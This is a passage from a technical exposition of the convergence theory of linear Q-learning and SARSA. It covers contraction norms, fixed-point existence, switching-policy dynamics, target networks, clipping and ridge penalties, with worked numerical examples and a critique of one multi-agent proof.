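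Ordinary linear regression is not an averager. In the two-state example, the fitted value at B is $0.4v_A + 0.8v_B$, whose weights sum to 1.2, the stretch found earlier. Nearest-neighbour averaging qualifies as an averager, but most neural networks do not. But an averager without an added constant cannot extrapolate a trend beyond the data, because its fitted values stay within the range spanned by the targets and zero.

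### Optimal stopping keeps the weighted norm

Some control problems contain a maximum that does not harm the weighted norm. In optimal stopping, the agent watches a Markov chain and decides at each state whether to stop and collect a known payoff $g(s)$ or to continue. An American option, which its holder may exercise on any day, is a standard case. Let $Q(s)$ be the value of continuing. Its Bellman operator is

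$$(FQ)(s) = r(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s)\,\max\{g(s'),\,Q(s')\}.$$

Since $g$ is the same for both functions, $|\max\{g, Q\} - \max\{g, Q'\}| \le |Q - Q'|$ at every state, with no comparison between estimates for different actions. The agent's decisions also do not affect the chain before the agent stops, so simulating the chain without stopping gives the right stationary weights. Then $F$ contracts with factor $\gamma$ in the weighted norm, and the rest of the on-policy argument follows, including the error bound. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved this case in a later paper (1999).

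### A condition on the behaviour policy

For linear Q-learning in general, Melo and colleagues give a sufficient condition on the data. Their setting has a compact state space, finitely many actions, a fixed behaviour policy whose chain mixes uniformly, and linearly independent features. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $x(s,a)\,x(s,a)^\top$ over the actions that the agent takes, and let $\Sigma^*(w)$ be the same average over the actions that are greedy for $w$. The algorithm converges with probability 1 if, for some $\eta > 0$ and all $w$,

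$$\Sigma \succeq 2(1+\eta)\,\gamma^2\,\Sigma^*(w),$$

where $\succeq$ means that the difference of the two sides is positive semidefinite. This is the condition in the corrected version of November 2026, which also replaces the original proof.

The proof follows two solutions of the mean flow and shows that they approach each other. Let $u$ be their difference, $a^2 = u^\top\Sigma u$, and $c^2$ the larger of the two values of $u^\top\Sigma^*u$ at the current parameters. Then

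$$\frac{d}{dt}\|u\|^2 \le -2a^2 + 2\gamma\sqrt{2a^2c^2} \le -2\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\eta}}\Big)a^2.$$

The factor 2 under the root arises because the two solutions have different greedy actions. The proof uses one solution's greedy actions to bound the difference where $x(s,a)^\top u$ is positive and the other's where it is negative, and combining the two bounds doubles the constant.

Melo and colleagues call the condition quite restrictive. If all actions have features of the same length, $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma^*(w)$ have the same trace, and the condition can hold only for $\gamma < 1/\sqrt2$. In the tabular case, where features are one-hot, it requires every action probability to be at least $2(1+\eta)\gamma^2$. With two equally likely actions it therefore fails from $\gamma = 0.5$ upwards, although tabular Q-learning converges for every $\gamma < 1$. The condition is best read as a requirement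 that the behaviour policy cover the features of every possible greedy policy, and cover them more strongly as $\gamma$ increases.

### A norm built from the problem

Lee and Lim do not fix a norm in advance. For any two parameter vectors and any state, the difference between the two maxima lies between the smallest and the largest difference over actions, so it equals a weighted average of those differences. The weights form a stochastic policy. If $w^*$ solves the projected Bellman equation, the error $e_k = w_k - w^*$ of the averaged algorithm therefore obeys $e_{k+1} = A_{\pi_k}e_k$ with

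$$A_\pi = I - \alpha X^\top D X + \alpha\gamma X^\top D P_\pi X,$$

where $P_\pi$ holds the transition probabilities between state-action pairs when $\pi$ picks the next action. The nonlinear maximum has become a linear system that switches from one matrix to another.

The joint spectral radius of these matrices is their worst long-run growth rate per step, over all possible orders of switching:

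$$\rho = \lim_{k\to\infty}\;\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k}\|A_{\pi_k}\cdots A_{\pi_1}\|^{1/k}.$$

Every stochastic policy gives an average of the matrices of deterministic policies, so the latter suffice. If $\rho < 1$, choose $\beta$ between $\rho$ and 1 and define

$$p(e)^2 = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\beta^{-2k}\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k}\|A_{\pi_k}\cdots A_{\pi_1}e\|^2.$$

The sum converges because the products shrink faster than $\beta^k$. Applying any $A_\pi$ shifts the sum by one place, so $p(A_\pi e) \le \beta\,p(e)$. The averaged update is then a contraction in the norm $p$, so the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution and the error falls geometrically. Without the condition, the equation may have no solution or several, as the next section shows. With independent samples, a small constant step $\alpha$ leaves a mean error of order $\sqrt\alpha$.

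This certificate applies to the tabular case, unlike the condition on the behaviour policy. With one-hot features and $\alpha \le 1$, every $A_\pi$ has non-negative entries and row sums of at most $1 - \alpha d_{\min}(1-\gamma)$, so $\rho$ is below one for every $\gamma < 1$. If the certificate holds for a given step size, it also holds for every smaller step size.

The certificate is still a worst-case test, so it can fail even when the algorithm converges. Lee and Lim give an example with one state, two actions with features 1 and $-2$, data shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and $\alpha = \gamma = 0.9$. The two matrices are the numbers 0.397 and $-1.304$, so $\rho = 1.304$ and the certificate fails, yet the averaged algorithm converges from every start. The second number applies only when $w$ is negative, and multiplying by it once makes $w$ positive, after which only the first number applies. With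 a step size of 0.5, the two numbers would be 0.665 and $-0.28$, and the certificate would hold. Computation is a more serious limitation. The certificate requires the transition probabilities and one matrix for every deterministic policy, which for 100 states and two actions means $2^{100}$ matrices, so it is a tool for theory and small problems.

### The same step in a multi-agent proof

The argument "projection is non-expansive, so the composition contracts" also appears in proofs for several agents, where it is easy to lose track of the norm. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, present MARTA, a scheme first posted in 2025 that trains a team to cope with failures. An extra learner, the Switcher, decides in each state whether to make one agent malfunction, at a cost $c$ per intervention. The theorem for linear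 function approximation uses the operator

$$FQ = r + \gamma P\min\{MQ,\,Q\},$$

where $MQ$ is $c$ plus the value of $Q$ when the faulty agent's action is the worst possible and the others respond as well as they can.

The proof does not specify a norm. Its projection is orthogonal, which requires a weighted norm, but the contraction of $F$ comes from an earlier lemma that uses a maximum-norm argument, bounding differences by their maximum over actions. $F$ does contract in the maximum norm, since taking minima and maxima never enlarges the largest difference.

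$F$ can expand distances in the weighted norm because $M$ can copy the value of a rare action, which has little weight in the norm, to a common one. Suppose there is one state and one agent that takes two actions with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and let $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The tables $(0, 0)$ and $(0, -10)$ are at distance 1 in the weighted norm. For the first table $\min\{MQ, Q\}$ is $(0, 0)$, and for the second it is $(-9, -10)$. If the next action follows the same probabilities, $P$ averages $(-9, -10)$ to $-9.01$, and the two updates are 8.1 apart.

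The earlier lemma has a separate fault in that it is also used to bound $\|MQ - Q'\|$ by $\gamma\|Q - Q'\|$. This bound cannot hold in any norm, because when $Q$ and $Q'$ are the same constant table, the right side is zero and the left side is the norm of the constant $c$.

The step does hold in the weighted norm if all the agents follow one fixed joint policy, $D$ contains that policy's stationary frequencies, and a fixed payoff replaces $MQ$, which makes the problem one of optimal stopping. It also holds in the maximum norm if the approximator is an averager. MARTA assumes a stationary process, but its agents and its Switcher change their policies as they learn, and $MQ$ depends on the estimates. *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (2019) applies the same step correctly to the evaluation of a single fixed policy, with the projection and the contraction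 both in the norm of that policy's stationary distribution. MARTA's proof establishes neither the convergence theorem nor the error bound with the factor $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ for general linear features.

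## Whether a fixed point exists, is unique and is any good

For a table, the equation $TQ = Q$ has exactly one solution, and acting greedily on it is optimal. With linear features, each part of that statement can fail. Write $\delta_w(s,a) = (TQ_w)(s,a) - Q_w(s,a)$ for the Bellman error, which is the average TD error at a pair. The mean update of linear Q-learning is zero when

$$X^\top D\,\delta_w = 0,$$

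and this is the projected Bellman equation in another form. For a table, $X$ is the identity, so the Bellman error must be zero at every pair the data visit. With two features and a million pairs, only two weighted sums of errors must be zero. Large errors can then cancel, and errors at rarely visited pairs hardly count.

### One parameter and a fixed training policy

Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, work out the case of a single non-negative feature $\psi(s,a)$ and a behaviour policy that does not depend on $w$. They minimise costs, but the result is easy to restate for rewards. Since $Q_w = w\psi$, the highest value at a successor state is $w$ times the largest feature there if $w \ge 0$, and $w$ times the smallest if $w < 0$. The mean update therefore consists of two straight pieces, $g + a_+w$ for $w \ge 0$ and $g + a_-w$ for $w < 0$, with

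$$g = \mathbb{E}[\psi r], \qquad a_+ = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(s,a)\max_{a'}\psi(s',a')\big] - \mathbb{E}[\psi^2],$$

and $a_-$ the same as $a_+$ with a minimum in place of the maximum. The slope $a_-$ is always negative. The smallest feature at $s'$ is no larger than the feature of the action the agent actually takes there, so the on-policy argument of the previous section applies. The slope $a_+$ can have either sign, which leaves three cases:

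- If $a_+ < 0$, there is one solution, and the flow reaches it from every start.
- If $a_+ > 0$ and $g < 0$, there are two solutions. The negative one is stable. The positive one repels, and from any start above it the parameter diverges.
- If $a_+ > 0$ and $g > 0$, the mean update is positive everywhere. There is no solution, and the parameter diverges from every start.

(The printed proposition swaps the sign conditions of the last two cases, but the paper's formula and plots agree with the version here.)

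A problem with one state and two actions shows all three. The actions have features 1 and 2, the agent picks each with probability 1/2, and both give the same reward $r$. Then $g = 1.5r$, $a_+ = 3\gamma - 2.5$ and $a_- = 1.5\gamma - 2.5$.

| $\gamma$ | $r$ | Solutions | Behaviour of the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | $w = 15$ | converges from every start |
| 0.9 | −1 | $w = -1.30$ and $w = 7.5$ | converges from below 7.5, diverges from above |
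| 0.9 | 1 | none | diverges from every start |

The sign of $a_+$ changes at $\gamma = 5/6$, the same threshold as for the two-state chain in the previous section. In the last row, both actions are worth exactly 10, yet the parameter grows without limit. This happens because the update always bootstraps from the action with feature 2, which has the maximum estimated value, while half of the updates are for the action with feature 1. The agent tries both actions equally often, so poor exploration is not the cause.

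Greedy behaviour would help here. If the agent always takes the second action when $w > 0$, the mean update at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $r = 1$ becomes $2 - 0.4w$. Its solution $w = 5$ gives that action its correct value of 10. Mehta and Meyn prove more generally that Q-learning with one parameter converges with probability 1 to one of finitely many solutions under suitable settings of the tamed Gibbs policy. This smooth, nearly greedy policy keeps the iterates bounded, as a later section explains. The proof relies on the fact that a bounded flow on a line cannot cycle. Mehta and Meyn note that in two dimensions a bounded flow can have periodic orbits.

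### Conditions for a unique solution

*Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (Lim and Lee, 2025) gives a sufficient condition for a fixed behaviour policy that also covers the tabular case. The condition applies to the matrix $\gamma X^\top D P_\pi X - X^\top D X$ for each greedy policy $\pi$. In every row, the diagonal entry must be negative, and its absolute value must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. If this holds for every greedy policy, the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and linear Q-learning with the usual decreasing step sizes converges to it with probability 1.

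With one-hot features, the diagonal entry of row $i$ plus the absolute values of the other entries is at most $-(1-\gamma)d_i$, so a table meets the condition whenever the data include every state-action pair. With a single non-negative feature, the condition is $a_+ < 0$, and the joint spectral radius test of Lee and Lim reduces to the same inequality for small step sizes. But each additional feature adds an entry to every row, which makes the condition harder to meet.

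### Why a jump in the policy can remove the solution

In practice, agents rarely train with a fixed policy. Most are $\epsilon$-greedy, which here means they take the action with the highest estimated value except for a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. The policy, and therefore $D$, changes abruptly whenever the top two actions swap ranks.

Lim and Lee give an example with one state, two actions with features 0.45 and 0.79, rewards 0.5 and −0.78, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent evaluates its own $\epsilon$-greedy policy, as SARSA does. When the parameter $w$ is positive, the second action is greedy, and its negative reward pushes $w$ down. When $w$ is negative, the first action is greedy, and its positive reward pushes $w$ up. For small $\epsilon$ the mean update therefore points towards zero from both sides, and no value of $w$ is a fixed point.

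The long-run behaviour follows from a short calculation. At $w = 0$ all estimated values are zero, so if the agent takes the second action in a share $p$ of steps, the mean update is

$$0.45 \times 0.5\,(1-p) - 0.79 \times 0.78\,p,$$

which is zero at $p \approx 0.27$. The parameter settles at zero while the policy keeps switching, in such proportions that the agent takes the losing action 27% of the time. It earns about 0.16 per step, against 0.5 for always taking the first action. Once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.27, exploration alone supplies that many losing actions, and a solution with negative $w$ appears.

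Existence is restored when the agent evaluates the policy it follows and that policy depends continuously on the parameters, as de Farias and van Roy (2001) proved in *On the existence of fixed points for approximate value iteration*. In outline, for each $w$, let $w^+$ be the on-policy TD solution for the policy $\pi_w$, held fixed. The previous section showed that this solution is unique, and the contraction bounds its values by $\|Xw^+\|_D \le r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If the policy always explores enough to keep every weight in $D$ above some positive level, and the features are linearly independent, all these $w^+$ lie in one ball. The map from $w$ to $w^+$ is continuous because $\pi_w$ is continuous in $w$, and by Brouwer's theorem a continuous map of a ball into itself has a fixed point.

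Brouwer's theorem replaces Banach's here, so the fixed point need not be unique and the theorem gives no way to reach it. Smoothing also doesn't improve the policy. If the agent in the example chooses actions by a softmax with inverse temperature $\tau$, then for large $\tau$ there is a solution near $w = -3/\tau$, where the agent still takes the losing action about 27% of the time. The existence result also uses SARSA's target, which averages over actions, rather than Q-learning's, which takes the maximum.

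### A second stable solution when the features are ideal

Mehta and Meyn show with a two-dimensional construction that these failures can occur even when the features can represent $Q^*$. They take a decision process with cost function $c$ and define a second cost function $c^\diamond$ for the same process. The two features are the optimal Q-functions for these costs, $Q^*$ and $Q^\diamond$. The parameter $(1, 0)$ then represents $Q^*$ exactly. Its Bellman error is zero at every state-action pair, so it solves the equation for any data.

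The parameter $(0, 1)$ represents $Q^\diamond$, whose Bellman error under the real costs is $c - c^\diamond$. In their numerical example there are two states and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1, and $\gamma = 0.75$. The costs are:

| State, action | Real cost $c$ | Invented cost $c^\diamond$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0, 1 | 1.03 | 4.49 |
| 1, 0 | 2.34 | 0.83 |
| 1, 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

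The greedy policy for $Q^\diamond$ takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, the pairs at which the two costs agree. An agent that acts greedily on $Q^\diamond$ therefore never observes an error. It overestimates the cost of action 1 in state 0 but never takes that action there, so it gets no data to correct the estimate. The optimal policy takes action 1 in both states and costs 2.92 from state 0, compared with 6.56 for the greedy policy.

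This second solution is also stable. Small changes in $w$ near $(0, 1)$ do not change the greedy policy, so Q-learning there behaves like on-policy TD for a fixed policy, and its matrix is negative definite. A perturbation argument extends the result to nearly greedy training. With the tamed Gibbs policy at inverse temperature $\kappa = 20$ and a share $\varepsilon = 0.001$ of extra exploration, the second solution moves only to $(0.0076, 0.9942)$.

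Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times from $(0.5, 0.6)$, for 5,000 steps each. They chose this start so that about half the runs would reach each of the two solutions, and about half did. The split therefore can't be used to estimate how often a typical run goes wrong, but it does show that sampling noise alone can determine which of the two policies a run produces.

Bellman completeness fails in this example because the Bellman update of the zero function is $c$, and no combination of $Q^*$ and $Q^\diamond$ equals $c$. If completeness held and the data covered every state-action pair, the feature projection would leave the Bellman update of any representable function unchanged. Every solution would then satisfy $TQ = Q$, so $Q^*$ would be the only solution.

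Random training, with $\varepsilon = 1$, leads to $(1, 0)$ from every start in this problem. Random actions reveal the difference between $c$ and $c^\diamond$, which removes the solution near $(0, 1)$, but Mehta and Meyn say that no theory explains the overall success. Random training is not a general remedy, because in the one-parameter example the same kind of training left Q-learning with no solution.

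Minimising the squared Bellman error directly does not help either. At $(0, 1)$ the error is zero at the two state-action pairs the agent normally visits, and has magnitude 3.47 and 1.51 at the other two. If exploratory actions are equally likely, the average squared error is only about 0.0025, although the policy's cost is more than twice the optimal cost. Mehta and Meyn find two local minima under the nearly greedy policy, and a stochastic gradient method ends in one or the other. Only the correct minimum remains under purely random training.

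### SARSA stays in a region and may keep switching

On-policy data rule out divergence for linear SARSA even when its policy jumps. There are finitely many $\epsilon$-greedy policies, and for each of them the mean update has the form $b + Aw$ with $A$ negative definite. Let $\beta$ be the largest length of any $b$, and choose $\lambda > 0$ so that $v^\top A v \le -\lambda\|v\|^2$ for all these matrices. Whichever policy is in force,

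$$\frac{d}{dt}\|w\|^2 \le 2\beta\|w\| - 2\lambda\|w\|^2,$$

so the flow moves inwards whenever $\|w\| > \beta/\lambda$. Geoffrey Gordon proved in 2000 that linear SARSA approaches a bounded region. What happens inside the region is another matter.

*Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) reanalyses an example that Gordon constructed in 1996. From a start state, the agent chooses an upper route that ends with reward 2 or a lower route that ends with reward 1. Each route passes through its own intermediate state, but the features merge these two states, so they share a single value $q$. Rewards are not discounted. When the agent prefers the upper route, $q$ moves towards $2-\epsilon$, and when it prefers the lower route, towards $1+\epsilon$.

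The estimates for both routes move toward $q$, and the preferred route's estimate moves faster because the agent updates it more often. Whenever $q$ lies below both estimates, the preferred route's estimate falls below the other and the policy switches. Gopalan and Thoppe conjecture that with decreasing steps $q$ and both estimates converge to a common value between $1+\epsilon$ and $2-\epsilon$, which depends on the run, while the policy may keep switching. A table would give each intermediate state its own entry, and the agent would learn that the upper route is better.

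Shangtong Zhang, Remi Tachet des Combes and Romain Laroche later studied this chattering for policies that are Lipschitz in the parameters, such as softmax policies. This assumption excludes $\epsilon$-greedy policies, which can jump when the parameters change slightly.

### Greedy regions and sliding

Gopalan and Thoppe analyse the jump directly, for both linear Q-learning and linear SARSA. They divide the parameter space into regions, one for each greedy policy. Inside a region the policy is constant and the mean flow is linear, with a single equilibrium that they call the region's landmark. If the landmark lies inside its own region, it solves the projected Bellman equation. If it lies elsewhere, the flow moves toward it but enters another region before reaching it, and then moves toward that region's landmark instead.

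The flow can also run towards a boundary from both sides. An ordinary differential equation may then have no solution at the boundary, so Gopalan and Thoppe use a differential inclusion, which allows every weighted average of the velocities on the two sides. Such an average can point along the boundary, and the path then slides along it until the velocities cancel. The switching at $w = 0$ in Lim and Lee's example is a one-dimensional case of this.

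Their theorem states that the iterates stay bounded and converge to a set within which the inclusion can lead from any point to any other, given arbitrarily small nudges. Such a set can be a single equilibrium or a closed cycle. The theorem assumes the usual step sizes, linearly independent features, an ergodic chain for every $\epsilon$-greedy policy, and definite matrices in all regions. SARSA always satisfies the last assumption. Q-learning may not, in which case the conclusion holds only for runs that stay bounded. Richard Sutton listed the behaviour of $\epsilon$-greedy linear SARSA as an open theoretical question in 1999.

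Gopalan and Thoppe tested a linear version of DQN, the deep Q-learning method known from Atari games, with a replay buffer and a target network. Their problem has two states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, and one of the two features is $Q^*$. They started three runs from the same parameters, chosen so that the initial greedy policy was optimal. One run converged to $Q^*$, one converged to a worse policy, and one ended up oscillating between two other policies.

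Their theorem covers a simplified variant that samples from the current policy's stationary distribution instead of a replay buffer, but its attractors match all three outcomes. From the transition probabilities and rewards they print, one can work out what each is worth:

| Where the run ends | Value of the greedy policy from the first state |
|---|---|
| at $Q^*$ | 2.58 |
| at the other landmark | 0.39 |
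| sliding between two regions | alternates between −1.34 and −2.38 |

Two of the three runs therefore ended with a worse policy than they started with, and the oscillating run switched between the two worst of the four available policies. The algorithm never compares the new policy's return with the old one's. Noise can carry the parameters over a boundary, and the flow beyond it may lead to another attractor.

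A second problem, with $\gamma = 0.75$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, has only one attractor, and its greedy policy is the worst of all four. That policy is worth −4.36 from the first state, while the best policy is worth −0.34. Every run converges to the same point without chattering, so an agent that starts with any of the other three policies ends up with a worse one.

A table with $\epsilon$-greedy exploration has the same jumps, because the visit frequencies change with the greedy policy. But in the tabular mean flow only the weights $D$ differ between regions, and the maximum-norm distance to $Q^*$ falls for any positive weights. Gopalan and Thoppe use this to prove convergence to $Q^*$.

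### How good the limiting policy is

If every entry of $Q_w$ is within $e$ of $Q^*$, the greedy action in any state has a true value at most $2e$ below the best. Following the greedy policy forever therefore loses at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$. The bound is useful only if $e$ is small, and solving the projected Bellman equation does not ensure that.

For averagers, the maximum-norm contraction gives an error bound. If the fit changes $Q^*$ by at most $e_0$ in any entry, the fixed point is within $e_0/(1-\gamma)$ of $Q^*$, and the greedy policy loses at most $2e_0/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is $200e_0$ for $\gamma = 0.9$. Van Roy, in *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, studies this loss for state aggregation and finds a benefit in weighting the projection by the state frequencies of the resulting policy, which on-policy TD does automatically.

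General linear features have no such guarantee, even with a fixed behaviour policy. In one of Lim and Lee's examples, with two states and two actions, the projected Bellman equation has two solutions. The greedy policy of the first is optimal, with an average reward of about 0.45 per step. The greedy policy of the second has an average reward of about −0.47 per step, yet Q-learning converges to this solution from any nearby starting point.

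Q-learning can also fail to reach a solution that has the optimal policy. Lim and Lee consider Q-learning with $\epsilon$-greedy behaviour in a single state with two actions, whose features are 0.5 and 1, with negative rewards and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the rewards are −0.78 and −0.1, the second action is better. All true values are negative, but a negative weight $w$ ranks the first action higher. For $\epsilon$ below about 0.04, the only solution has this wrong ranking. More exploration adds a solution with positive $w$ and the right ranking, but Q-learning moves away from it. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, this solution is at $w \approx 8.3$ and gives both actions positive values despite the negative rewards. Q-learning moves to the wrong policy if it starts below this $w$ and diverges if it starts above.

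Because theory offers little assurance, Mehta and Meyn suggest running the algorithm many times, estimating the return of each learned policy, and keeping the best. This works when some runs reach a good solution, as about half did in their experiment. It would not help in Gopalan and Thoppe's second problem, where every run produces the worst policy, so getting the same policy from every run is not evidence that the policy is good.

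## Imposed bounds and altered algorithms

When linear Q-learning lacks a contraction, bounded iterates or a solution, researchers can change the algorithm to make a convergence proof possible. Liu and colleagues list ball projection, target networks, replay buffers and regularisation among the changes that earlier analyses relied on. Each repairs a particular step of the proof, but many also change what the algorithm converges to.

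### Ball projection

For a ball of radius $R$, the projected update is

$$w \leftarrow \Gamma_R\big(w + \alpha\,\delta\,x(s,a)\big), \qquad \Gamma_R(v) = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \|v\| \le R,\\ R\,v/\|v\| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This supplies the bounded iterates that the averaging of noise requires. If no feature vector is longer than $x_{\max}$, the TD error is at most $r_{\max} + (1+\gamma)x_{\max}R$, so before scaling by $\alpha$ no update is longer than

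$$G = x_{\max}\big(r_{\max} + (1+\gamma)\,x_{\max}R\big).$$

The noise is the difference between an update and its mean, so its length is at most $2G$. In one version of their finite-time analysis, Lee and Lim use the same kind of bound for a box instead of a ball.

The projection must also leave the rest of the proof intact. For on-policy TD the Lyapunov function is the squared distance to the solution $w^*$, and $\Gamma_R$ never increases the distance to a point inside the ball. If $w^*$ lies outside, the algorithm cannot reach it. The bound $\|Xw^*\|_D \le r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ from the previous section gives a sufficient radius,

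$$R = \frac{r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma = X^\top D X$. This eigenvalue depends on the state frequencies, which the agent does not know, so the usual advice is to choose $R$ generously. But the noise bound grows with $R$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $r_{\max} = 1$, $\lambda_{\min} = 0.01$ and features of length at most 1, the radius is 1,000 and the bound on the mean squared noise is about 16 million.

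Off-policy data causes a worse problem. In the two-state chain with equal visits and $\gamma = 0.9$, the mean update is $+0.2w$. On the interval $[-R, R]$, a positive parameter grows until it reaches $R$, where the projection cancels any further increase, and a negative one falls to $-R$. From a positive start, the values of A and B settle at 100 and 200 with $R = 100$, and at 1,000 and 2,000 with $R = 1000$. The correct parameter, $w = 0$, lies inside both intervals. The projected algorithm stays bounded and converges, but its limit depends only on the radius and the sign of the starting point. A simple check is to repeat the run with a larger radius and see whether the answer grows.

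The path can also slide along the boundary when there are several parameters. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, note that the projected flow contains an extra term that pushes the path back inside. Because of this term, the limit set is unclear even when the map that drives the flow is a contraction. They avoid the boundary with a second projection, which makes sense only with a target network.

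### Freezing the target

A target network is a copy $\bar w$ of the parameters that stays fixed while the agent updates $w$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\bar w}(s',a') - Q_w(s,a)\,\big]\,x(s,a).$$

The target no longer depends on $w$, so it plays the part of a label in ordinary regression. The mean update is

$$X^\top D\,(TQ_{\bar w} - Xw) = -\tfrac12\nabla_w\,\|Xw - TQ_{\bar w}\|_D^2,$$

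which is gradient descent on a least-squares error. The matrix that multiplies $w$ is $-\Sigma$. It is negative definite for any data that cover the features, whether on-policy or off-policy, because the troublesome term with $\gamma P$ now acts on $\bar w$. The inner loop therefore converges to the least-squares fit $w^+ = \Sigma^{-1}X^\top D\,TQ_{\bar w}$, or equivalently

$$Xw^+ = \Pi T X\bar w.$$

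The algorithm then copies $w^+$ into $\bar w$ and repeats. These repeated updates perform projected value iteration, whose convergence proof requires $\Pi T$ to be a contraction. Freezing the target therefore moves the need for a contraction from the inner loop to the outer loop.

A target network is enough for convergence in Baird's example, because the features can represent every value function and $\Pi T$ is simply $T$. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022), in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, prove convergence for all problems with such complete features and confirm it in simulation on a version of Baird's example. A target network is not enough in the two-state chain with equal visits, where each copy multiplies the parameter by $1.2\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this factor is 1.08, so $w$ grows about 2,200-fold after 100 copies.

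Chen and colleagues use a control problem to make the same point. It has two states and two actions, and action 1 always leads to state 1, action 2 to state 2. A single feature takes the values 1, 2, 2 and 4 on the four state-action pairs, the rewards are the same four numbers, and the agent picks both actions equally often. For positive $\bar w$, one full fit gives

$$w^+ = 1 + 1.2\gamma\,\bar w.$$

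At $\gamma = 0.9$ the projected Bellman equation has no solution, and the parameter grows without limit from the usual start at zero.

### Clipping the values

Chen and colleagues also add truncation, which clips every value that enters a target to the interval $[-B, B]$, where $B = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. This is the box from the tabular boundedness proof. Unlike the radius of a ball in parameter space, $B$ depends only on the discount factor and the largest reward, and $Q^*$ always lies inside the box. Clipping also takes little computation, since the algorithm clips only the values at the successor state it has just seen.

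The reason it works shows up when one tries to prove convergence without it. Write $Q_t$ for the values after $t$ copies and suppose that every inner loop runs to completion. Then $Q_{t+1} = \Pi TQ_t$, and the triangle inequality gives

$$\|Q_{t+1} - Q^*\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|Q_t - Q^*\|_\infty + \|\Pi TQ_t - TQ_t\|_\infty.$$

This uses the contraction of $T$ alone, in its own norm, and treats the projection as an error. The trouble is that the error can grow in proportion to $Q_t$. With clipping, $Q_t$ stays in the box and the error has a finite maximum $E$, taken over all clipped functions that can serve as targets. Adding up the geometric series leaves an error of at most $E/(1-\gamma)$ in the limit. (The printed definition of $E$ covers only representable functions inside the box. A clipped function need not be representable, so the proof needs the larger set.)

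The full theorem has three more terms, which account for the starting error, inner loops that stop early, and sampling noise. It covers a single trajectory under a fixed policy that tries every action. The number of samples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the floor grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues conclude that with a table, or under Bellman completeness, the floor is zero and the algorithm approaches $Q^*$.

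In their two-state control problem the clipping level is 40, and the parameter settles at about 12.3:

| State, action | True optimal value | Clipped estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 35.2 | 12.3 |
| 1, 2 | 38.0 | 24.6 |
| 2, 1 | 36.2 | 24.6 |
| 2, 2 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

The greedy policy is optimal even though one estimate is wrong by 23, and Chen and colleagues also found it to be optimal in simulation. The theorem cannot explain this success, because $E$ is about 23 and the floor is therefore about 230, while an algorithm that always returned zero would be wrong by at most 40.

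The bound also does not establish convergence. If the algorithm converges, its limit solves $Q = \mathrm{clip}(\Pi TQ)$. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a solution, but Chen and colleagues leave open whether it is unique.

### Penalties on the weights

Ridge regularisation adds a pull towards zero, with a strength $\eta > 0$ that the user chooses:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,[\,\delta\,x(s,a) - \eta\,w\,].$$

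A large enough $\eta$ makes the mean flow of linear Q-learning contract, even without a target network. Let $u$ be the difference between two solutions of the flow under a fixed behaviour policy. By Lee and Lim's switching argument, the maximum acts on $u$ as an average under some policy $\pi$ would, so

$$\tfrac12\frac{d}{dt}\|u\|^2 = \gamma\,u^\top X^\top DP_\pi X u - u^\top\Sigma u - \eta\|u\|^2 \le (\gamma c - \eta)\,\|u\|^2,$$

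where $c$ is the largest norm of $X^\top DP_\pi X$ over all policies. If $\eta > \gamma c$, all solutions approach one another and the flow has exactly one limit. Lim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Regularized Q-learning*, proved that an appropriate penalty is indeed enough for convergence. A year earlier, Zhang and colleagues had found it unclear how tuning $\eta$ could ensure this for control.

The penalty moves the limit, and the one-state problem of the previous section shows how far. With features 1 and 2, a reward of 1 for both actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, its mean update was $1.5 + 0.2w$ for $w \ge 0$, and it had no solution. A penalty changes the update to $1.5 + (0.2-\eta)w$, so for every $\eta > 0.2$ the only solution is $w = 1.5/(\eta - 0.2)$:

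| $\eta$ | $w$ | Estimated values of the two actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | no solution | diverge |
| 0.25 | 30 | 30 and 60 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 and 10 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 and 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.15 and 0.31 |

Both true values are 10, and the closest representable pair is 6 and 12. A penalty just above the threshold stabilises the algorithm at enormous values, and a large one drives the estimates to zero. The best penalty here is $\eta = 0.45$, but finding it requires knowing the true values.

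Q-learning with a penalty still needs a small step size. In Lee and Lim's one-state example, Q-learning multiplies the parameter by $-4$ at each step. Adding a penalty with $\eta = 1$ changes the factor to $-4.5$, so the parameter still diverges, even though the penalised version of projected value iteration converges.

For a table, where no penalty is needed, the damage has a simple description. Chen and colleagues take $n$ state-action pairs that the data visit equally often. The penalised solution then satisfies

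$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{1+\eta n}\Big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]\Big).$$

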